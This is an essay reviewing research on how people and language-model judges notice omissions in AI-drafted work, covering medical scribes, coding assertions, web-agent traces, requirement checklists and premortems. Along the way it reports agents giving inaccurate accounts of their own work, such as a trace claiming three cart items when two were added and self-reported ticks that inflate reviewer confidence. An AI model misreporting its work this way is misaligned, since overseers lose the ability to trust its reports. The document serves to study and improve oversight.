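Kaufman and colleagues found no sign that experience or skill in Python made people more accurate, but Dissanayake and colleagues found that skill helped. The tasks may explain the difference. A programmer who doubts a function can try it on an example, as many of Dissanayake's participants did, and a good programmer will think of better examples. Judging an assertion means following a dense line of logic, which people may not learn to do from years of ordinary programming.

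These averages show that detection was poor, but not how people reached their verdicts. To find out, Kaufman and colleagues had ten other programmers think aloud while judging five assertions each. In 31 of the 50 cases, the programmer started with the plain-English description, formed an expectation from it, and then read the code. One function's description required all the inputs to be integers, but the incorrect assertion did not check this. One programmer said that it was "entirely missing the integer criterion." In the main experiment, 75% of the people who saw this assertion rejected it. This is the clearest example in these studies of readers noticing an omission because the description led them to expect what was missing.

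Another function was supposed to return the items that two lists share, without repeats. Only 10% of programmers rejected its incorrect assertion, which didn't remove repeats from the first list when computing the expected answer. If the first list contained the number 1 twice, the assertion would require two 1s and raise an error on a correct result. But the assertion also included an expression that counts how often each item occurs, and a reader checking whether it dealt with repeats might well see that expression and assume it did.

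The timetable defect may have escaped notice for a similar reason. A reader looking for a comparison between the end of one class and the start of the next would have found one in the code. Nobody has tested this idea, but it suggests that an omission is hardest to see when something similar is in its place.

Kaufman and colleagues also tested comments that explained the assertions. Some comments left out a condition, such as one saying that the results are sorted but not that they contain no repeats. Programmers were right 54% of the time with these incomplete comments and 63% with no comment. That difference could be due to chance, but they did significantly worse with incomplete comments than with exact ones. They were also more confident with an incomplete comment than with none (4.25 against 3.99). An agent's summary that leaves out a condition could have the same effect on a reviewer.

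### Doctors and AI-written drafts

Many doctors now use AI "scribes", which listen to a consultation and draft the note for the patient's record. The doctor checks and signs it. *One note in three* (2026), an audit of three such products, cites a large study in which doctors found invented content in 1.47% of the sentences in AI-written notes and omissions from 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts. The two percentages have different bases, but omissions were the most common error in several other audits too.

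*For the record*, a review, suggests that omissions may be particularly hard to catch, because the doctor has to recognise what is absent instead of correcting what is there. It also reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, but these figures do not separate omissions from other errors.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which Biro and colleagues planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients and asked physicians to review them. The physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the omissions, and about the same share of the objective errors.

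This result counts against the idea that omissions are always harder to notice. But it comes from only one experiment and depends on which errors the researchers planted. An obvious omission and a subtle false statement could easily have equal detection rates. The rates also don't show whether the physicians who caught an omission had expected the missing item or found the omission some other way.

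Language models that check such work do detect omissions much less reliably than added or altered statements. Fox and colleagues gave models a transcript and two versions of a medical note, one correct and one with a single error, and had them score each version separately. Across eight ways of setting up the task, the models gave the faulty note the lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered statement, counting ties as half. When the error was an omission, the range was 50% to 63%, and guessing would give 50%. A company that replaces its human reviewer with a model may therefore miss a larger share of omissions than of false statements.

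In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025), six emergency physicians in Seoul wrote discharge notes for 50 past cases, then took an hour's break and edited AI drafts for the same cases. One draft described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians deleted this, and the least experienced left it in. One false statement is too few for a reliable catch rate, but someone who knew the case could easily have been surprised by the splint.

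Six other drafts had omissions. Song and colleagues compared these with the notes the physicians had written by hand, not with their edited drafts, so the study did not measure how often physicians caught the omissions. Of the 36 handwritten notes, 21 left out the same item as the draft, which Song and colleagues take as a sign that the items were not very important.

They may be right, but they had trained the model on discharge cases from the same emergency department, so it may have learned to leave out what the department's doctors usually leave out. Doctors who expect a note to look like the department's other notes can notice a departure from usual practice, but they would miss a gap that everyone shares. Gaps are common in doctors' own notes. Fox and colleagues used language models to audit 98 clinician-written notes against transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in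 every note. In the larger of the two collections, most discrepancies were missing facts.

Editing did not make the drafts in Seoul more complete. Three other physicians, who did not know which drafts had been edited, rated the unedited ones 4.34 out of 5 for completeness and the edited ones 4.23. The edited drafts were more concise, so the physicians who edited them seem to have removed more than they added. They spent a median of 32 seconds on each draft, which left little time to consider what else it should contain.

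Studies of routine use can't show how often reviewers catch omissions. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians rated 356 drafts and reported omissions separately from invented content. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* examined changes to drafts from 200 visits. Clinicians most often changed symptoms and orders, such as tests and procedures. Both studies depend on clinicians noticing a problem, so an omission that nobody noticed does not appear in either.

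### What developers do in ordinary work

People in experiments know that someone is studying how they check work. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) asked 17 developers how they check agents in their normal jobs. All used agents at least weekly, and 12 worked at the same company as the researchers. The interviews show which kinds of evidence developers look at, but they give no catch rates.

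Few developers watched an agent while it worked, and those who did mostly glanced at its actions. Some became suspicious if a job ran unusually long, a violated expectation they could notice without reading anything. Most checking happened afterwards. One developer read and approved every line because colleagues would later rely on him to know what the code did. Others said they could not keep up with the volume, or that they only superficially understood code they had not written.

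They had developed shortcuts, some of which depend on expectations. One developer quickly checked that the agent had not missed any important files in its analysis, which works only for someone who knows which files are important. The same developer sometimes gave two agents the same task and felt more confident if they agreed. Agreement is some evidence against mistakes that only one agent would make, but both agents could leave out a step that neither was told to take.

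Other shortcuts could lead developers to miss an omission. Several treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, as many of Dissanayake's participants did. When the work involved an unfamiliar programming language or library, some trusted the agent because they had little choice, not knowing what the code should have included.

Several developers also judged the work by the plan the agent had drafted, often with their help, before it started. "I just look at the plan," one said, adding that he didn't care what the agent did in between. Agreeing on a plan is a good way to form expectations. If the database engineer and her agent had written "back up the data" at the top of a plan, she would have had a specific step to look for in the trace. But if she read only the plan, she would see the backup listed whether or not the agent had made one.

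The models that Fox and colleagues tested had trouble with a similar gap. When a fact was missing entirely from a note, the best of the eight set-ups gave the faulty note the lower score in 69% of pairs. When the main statement of the fact was missing but another mention remained elsewhere in the note, it did so in 53% of pairs, hardly better than guessing.

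## Can written expectations and requirement lists do the noticing?

If the engineer's screen always had a row labelled "Backup", a missing backup line would show up as an empty row, and she wouldn't have to notice the absence on her own. Some designers of review software want to handle every foreseeable absence this way because they think a reviewer's attention and memory are too unreliable. They want the display to mark whatever is missing, for example with an empty box, a question mark or a count that falls short.

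There are good reasons to expect written lists to help. In the experiments on omission neglect, people judged products more cautiously once something signalled that information was missing. A beginner can also see an empty row as easily as an expert can. Airlines already use a version of this idea. In *Safety Benefits of Electronic Checklists*, Boorman (2001) examined two decades of airline accidents, including some in which crews had skipped a checklist or an item on it. He describes electronic checklists as a way to reduce or eliminate several errors that crews make with paper ones.

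The main evidence on agents comes from three studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm.

### What people missed in the ordinary trace

In the first study, each participant gave a web-browsing agent three tasks to run at the same time. Participants could read the agent's trace, look through screenshots or watch the browser live. One task was to price a family's aquarium passes, and 10 of the 12 answers were wrong. Of the six participants whose agent had estimated the youth price, three noticed this, but none of them reached the right answer.

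The agent also assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, and residency affects the price. Only two people noticed, one because the agent prompted them and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. In another task, the agent had to collect every tuna appetiser from a recipe site. Most of the wrong results came from runs in which it never scrolled down to the appetiser section, although its heading was on the screen.

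A list could have exposed these gaps, because a line such as "Youth price: not found, estimated" is hard to overlook. But a list will be wrong if it is filled in from wrong information. One participant added garlic puffs and fries to a pizza order and believed the trace, which showed that the agent had put three items in the cart when it held only two. A checklist filled in from that trace would have marked all three as done.

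### Flowcharts, cited text and requirements

For the second study, the researchers made three kinds of summary by hand and asked 12 people, eight of them from the first study, to judge whether an agent's finished answers were correct. The summaries were a flowchart of the agent's main steps, a short text whose underlined phrases led to screenshots, and a list of requirements and assumptions. A requirement is something that must be true for the answer to be right, for example that a train fare is for a Friday. An assumption is a choice the agent made that affects the answer, for example that a museum membership need not cover guests. Participants could always see the full trace too.

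| Summary | Wrong answers identified | Right answers judged correctly | Average time on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 7.1 minutes |
| Cited text | 52% | 83% | 4.9 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 9.0 minutes |

The list did best, but the percentages for wrong answers correspond to only 9, 12 and 15 judgments out of 23. Each summary also covered different tasks, so the list may have had easier ones. People spent longest with the list and went back to the full trace more often (eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the cited text), so some of its advantage may come from that extra reading.

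Participants' explanations of their verdicts are more informative than the percentages. Some found errors by comparing the agent's path with the one they would have taken. One saw that the agent had never read the individual reviews to check whether the reviewer had a child. This participant expected a step and noticed it was missing, much as naturalistic researchers would predict. Others made the same comparison and accepted a wrong answer, including one who wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did."

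Someone who expects certain steps will notice if the agent leaves one out. But if the agent opens the right page and reads the wrong number, every expected step is there, and the familiar sequence makes the answer look sound. This may be why the flowchart did worst, since it summarised the steps and hid how well the agent had carried them out.

### A display that found no more errors

The third study was a fairer comparison. Twelve new participants judged eight answers each, four with the agent's ordinary trace and four with an improved display. Half the answers in each set were wrong. The improved display added the requirements and assumptions to the trace and linked each to the relevant text and screenshots. It marked a requirement with a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if its status was unknown, and a red cross if the evidence contradicted it.

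Overall accuracy rose from 73% (35 of 48 judgments correct) to 77% (37 of 48). Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report averages that let us work out where the two extra correct judgments came from.

| | Ordinary trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers identified | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
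| Confidence after accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |

Participants caught the same number of errors with and without the new display, but they found errors faster with it, in an average of 230 seconds instead of 271. Their accuracy rose slightly, entirely because they rejected fewer correct answers.

The confidence figures are more worrying. With the ordinary trace, people who accepted a wrong answer were noticeably less sure than people who accepted a right one, so an employer could have used low confidence to choose which jobs to recheck. That difference disappeared with the new display. Confidence after a miss was higher with the new display, but this increase is uncertain because there were only 11 misses in each condition and the 95% confidence interval barely excludes zero.

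The study may also understate the display's effect. Participants could use the web freely, and many redid the task themselves, which would tend to narrow the difference between the two conditions. Several said they wouldn't do this in ordinary work. A reviewer who won't redo the task depends more on the display, which increases both the benefit of a good list and the harm of a misleading one.

### Why a tick might reassure too much

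The ticks in the third study were based on the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly reported in its trace that it had met a requirement, the researchers gave that requirement a green tick. A tick therefore added little to the information in the trace, but it looked like the result of a check. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that these highly visible marks might have contributed to the extra confidence, though they did not test a version without them.

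A row of ticks can also look like several pieces of evidence when it is only one, and a reviewer can't tell which from the row alone. Suppose half of an agent's answers are wrong, right answers always earn a tick on each of five requirements, and a wrong answer earns any given tick 60% of the time. If the five ticks came from independent checks, a full row would cut the chance of an error from 50% to about 7%. If they all came from one mistaken account, so that a wrong answer gets either every tick or none, a full row would cut it only to about 38%.

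Ticked items may also discourage people from looking further. Degani and Palmer (1991), in *Electronic checklists*, had 12 airline crews fly a simulator with a paper checklist or one of two electronic ones. One electronic version marked completed items automatically, while the other required the crew to acknowledge each item. They found evidence of a possible drawback to a checklist that does all the monitoring for the crew. Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, concluded that crews gather less information when a checklist encourages them to judge the aircraft's state from the checklist instead of the instruments.

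An automatic checklist on an aircraft gets its information from sensors, but an agent's list may get it from sentences the agent wrote. One sensible remedy would be to tick "Backup" only when software finds the file in storage. Another would be to leave the box empty until the reviewer has looked, as in the version that made crews acknowledge each item. Neither remedy seems to have been tested in an experiment with agents.

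A long list of requirements can make a partial check feel thorough. One participant in the third study admitted there were too many requirements to check them all, but still thought it was good to have them. Others checked the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere.

### Showing what the agent did not do

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues propose that displays show, along with the agent's actions, what it looked for and did not find, the dead ends it reached and the choices it could have made differently. Participants had asked for this. In the second study, one preferred the list because it was the only summary that showed what the agent had been unable to find, while the others gave an impression of confidence.

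The yellow question mark is a small but useful part of this proposal because "the museum has no youth price" and "the agent found no youth price" are different facts. An ordinary trace can easily obscure that difference, and it can obscure assumptions too. Once the line "Assumed the family lives outside Washington" is on the screen, the reviewer only has to decide whether it is true, which is easy for most people when the question is where they live.

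Assumptions are harder to list completely than failed searches, because an agent's software can record every search that returned nothing, but nobody can record every alternative the agent never considered. Two participants became suspicious when a summary listed few or no assumptions, because they expected that kind of task to involve more. They were still noticing an absent cue, although the display was supposed to make that unnecessary.

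A different design gives the reviewer the evidence itself. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) describes a system that picks out the web pages behind an agent's answer and reopens them as live pages, with the agent's filters and search terms still in place. In one case, an agent had searched for flats in Highland Park instead of Detroit. A reviewer could see the wrong place name highlighted on the page, correct it there and get the right results.

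A requirement list can make some absences obvious. An agent asked to find the wheelchair-accessible bar nearest to a Philadelphia museum answered from what it already knew, without consulting any pages. The reviewer would see an answer with no evidence pages.

The system can also create gaps and hide them. It found 182 of the 211 pages that Zhang and colleagues judged important across 96 tasks, so a page may be missing because of the software and not the agent. To keep the display short, the system also leaves out abandoned plans and blocked pages, which could easily include a failed search for a youth price. Showing only what supports the answer makes that support easy to check, but it tends to hide what the agent did not do.

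Zhang and colleagues tested the system with 14 people, who each judged eight answers and corrected any they thought wrong. The comparison condition showed the agent's response and links to its sources, and both conditions included the trace. People reached correct answers in an average of 130 seconds with the live pages and 168 seconds without them. They ended with the correct answer in 82% of cases with the pages and 75% without, a difference that could be due to chance. When the agent's answer was wrong, they ended with the correct one in 19 of 28 cases (68%) with the pages and 17 of 28 (61%) without. Average confidence was 6.05 out of 7 with the pages and 4.82 without.

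So in two experiments, a better display made people faster and more confident without clearly making them more accurate. Recordings from the second experiment suggest a reason. When people got a case right without the live pages, about a quarter of the time they had started by going straight to the web and doing the task themselves. With the live pages, none of them started that way. Some participants also mainly checked that the agent had taken the expected actions, without looking closely at whether those actions were right.

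### Forming a view before looking

If reading a finished account keeps people from thinking for themselves, one answer is to make them think before they read it. Designers of decision aids do this with *cognitive forcing functions*, which interrupt quick acceptance, for instance by asking for a person's own judgment before showing the machine's advice. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, which found that such functions can reduce overreliance on AI. Both Zhang and colleagues and the Microsoft group suggest adding them to tools for reviewing agents, but neither group tested one.

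The method needs some adapting, because a doctor can diagnose a patient before hearing a computer's diagnosis, but a reviewer can't judge an agent's work before seeing it. The reviewer can instead predict what she will find. Before opening the database job, the engineer could write down that she expects one backup file, two altered tables and a run of at least twenty minutes, and then compare the record with these specific predictions.

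No published study seems to have tested whether making predictions before reading an agent's trace helps reviewers notice omissions. The nearest support comes from consumers who judged products more moderately after thinking about their criteria, and from the pilots who saw the risk in a route because they had drawn it themselves. A direct test would be easy to run. Researchers could plant omissions in a set of traces, have half the reviewers write predictions before reading, and give the other half equal extra time to read. Otherwise, any benefit might come from the additional time spent on the review.

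Gary Klein's *premortem* is a bolder form of prediction. According to Harvard Business Review's *Performing a Project Premortem*, it helps project teams identify risks at the outset, partly by making it safe for doubters to speak up. In the procedure Collins describes in *The premortem*, the leader tells the team to imagine that the project has failed spectacularly. Each person privately writes down every reason they can think of, and then they take turns reading one out until they have shared them all. In one of Klein's examples, nobody at a 90-minute kickoff meeting mentioned an upcoming corporate review. The premortem revealed that the team had left no time to prepare a business case for it.

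A reviewer could adapt this by imagining that, three months from now, the company discovers that the agent left out something important, and asking what it was. The reviewer can't answer "nothing", because the imagined scenario already includes an omission.

The evidence for premortems is weaker than their popularity suggests. Klein wrote that imagining an event has already happened improves people's ability to *correctly* identify reasons for it by 30%, citing a 1989 experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington. Collins points out that the experiment found about 30% *more* reasons and did not assess their quality. More ideas may still help someone looking for omissions, since one good idea among several poor ones is enough, but each poor idea takes time to check.

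In 2010, Veinott and colleagues compared five ways of evaluating a plan, using 178 students and a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. The premortem lowered confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or only cons. After people thought of solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group. Lower confidence is useful if it makes a reviewer look harder, but the experiment did not measure how many real flaws people found.

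A 2016 experiment by Gallop and Bischoff came closer to measuring that. They put 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six and gave each team 45 minutes to find risks in a plan, taken from a real case, to add a new fuse to a torpedo. Some teams used a premortem and others brainstormed. Expert judges who did not know which method each team had used rated more of the premortem teams' risks as both creative and plausible. The premortem teams were also better at identifying the serious risks that people in the real case had missed. This is encouraging, but finding risks in a plan that invites speculation is a different task from noticing that one particular step is missing from a trace.

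In studies with 2,345 people, Gandhi (2021) found that premortems reduced overconfidence but had a side effect. People tended to blame their imagined failures on things outside their control, such as bad luck, rather than on their own skill or effort. A reviewer might likewise think of the agent's faults more readily than their own, such as never having opened the trace.

The machine can also respond after the person has done some work. In a pilot study, Guerlain, Smith and Obradovich gave 32 certified medical technologists a computer aid for laboratory analyses. For some, the computer completed parts of the analysis on request. For others, it monitored them as they did the whole analysis and criticised their work. Errors were 29% more frequent when the computer did parts of the analysis.

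A program can critique work it couldn't do itself. According to a report from DRDC Valcartier, a Canadian defence research centre, critiquing programs can work with limited knowledge, which suits open-ended work. A program that knows only that database changes usually affect access permissions could still prompt the engineer to explain why her list of expectations doesn't mention them. Delegating the work to an agent gives up the main advantage of having a program critique a person's work, because the person no longer does the analysis. Writing the expectations would restore a small part of that advantage.

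### Five expected marks for 120 invoices

In an invented example, a company has an agent match each of 120 supplier invoices to the bank payment that settled it. Before opening the agent's work, the reviewer spends five minutes listing five signs of a complete job, then compares the work with her list.

| What she expected | What she found | What it meant |
|---|---|---|
| A result for each of the 120 invoices | 112 matched and 5 unmatched | Three invoices have no result |
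| The same total for matched invoices and their payments | £86,240 for both | As expected |
| A reason for each unmatched invoice | Five reasons | As expected |
| Credit notes set against the invoices they reduce | No credit notes | Unclear until she checks |
| A manager's approval for each payment over £5,000 | Four payments, four approvals | As expected |

The agent's summary reports 112 matches and 5 exceptions, and nothing in it looks wrong. The reviewer adds the figures, which come to 117, only because she wrote 120 on the first line of her list. She searches for the other three invoices and finds that they were scans the agent could not open. Without the list, she might well have read the careful explanations of the five exceptions and been satisfied.

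The fourth line is a false alarm. She expected some credit notes, which reduce what the company owes, because suppliers issue two or three in most months. She spends fifteen minutes asking the purchasing department and learns that there were none this month. She could avoid this next time by requiring the agent to report how many it found and where it looked, as in "Credit notes found: 0, in these two folders". She could then tell a month without credit notes from a search that never took place.

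The list does not cover a third problem. The agent matched invoices to payments by amount, date and supplier name, but did not compare account numbers. A fraudster had sent the company false bank details, so one payment of £3,400 went to an account that does not belong to the supplier. The invoice has a match, the totals agree and the payment is too small to need approval. Nobody in the reviewer's department had seen this fraud before, so nobody thought to add "each payment went to the supplier's own account" to the list.

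Whether the list is worthwhile depends partly on whether she keeps looking after the fifth line. Suppose that ten jobs a year have one omission each, and that she would notice four of the omissions unaided. If the list covers seven of the ten and she checks it carefully, she catches seven. If she then looks for other omissions, she may catch one of the remaining three. But if the list covers only three and she stops at the end of it, she catches three, one fewer than she would without a list. The fault-tree experiments, in which mechanics made too little allowance for the branches missing from a diagram, suggest that people are tempted to stop at the end.

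### Who should write the list

The easiest way to get a list of requirements is to have the agent write it, which takes seconds. Its list may be longer and tidier than the reviewer's, and it will often include things she has forgotten. But an agent that doesn't think of comparing account numbers while doing the job may not think of it while writing the requirements either. It would then skip the comparison and still mark every requirement on its list as met.

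A second list adds more when its author forgets different things from the first author. If the reviewer and the agent each overlook three marks in ten, and their oversights are unrelated, only about one mark in ten is missing from both lists, but if they overlook the same three, the second list adds nothing. Most jobs probably fall somewhere between these cases. Using a second model from another company may not help much if both models learned the work from similar documents.

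The Microsoft researchers prepared the requirements and assumptions by hand, so their results don't show how good an agent's own list would be. A working product would need software to write the list, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues say the software might make mistakes.

The reviewer should also write her own requirement list, even a short one, before she looks at the agent's. A participant in the second study complained that an agent's citations "force us to think in the same way", so that people can check only the path the agent took. A requirement list that arrives with the work could have the same effect. Once she has her own list, she should check the agent's for anything to add. The agent or another model can then criticise the combined list. With the medical technologists, the computer did better in that role.

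For work that recurs, experienced colleagues could contribute too. Klein (2020), in *Naturalistic Decision Making Tools*, mentions the *critical cue inventory*, a collection of the cues that experts describe in critical decision interviews. An accounts department could build one for invoices, provided the interviewers ask what people expected to see and didn't. Otherwise it may leave out absences, as the list of 41 fireground cues did. Past mistakes are another source. After the fraud, the department will add a line about account numbers.

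People also change their minds about what they want. In the first study, several participants revised their goals after seeing partial results. One noticed that the agent had found only five of six tuna recipes and decided that five was probably enough. A list written beforehand can't anticipate such changes, so the reviewer needs to be able to alter it. She should record any change, though, because lowering a requirement after seeing that the agent missed it can also be a way to excuse the omission.
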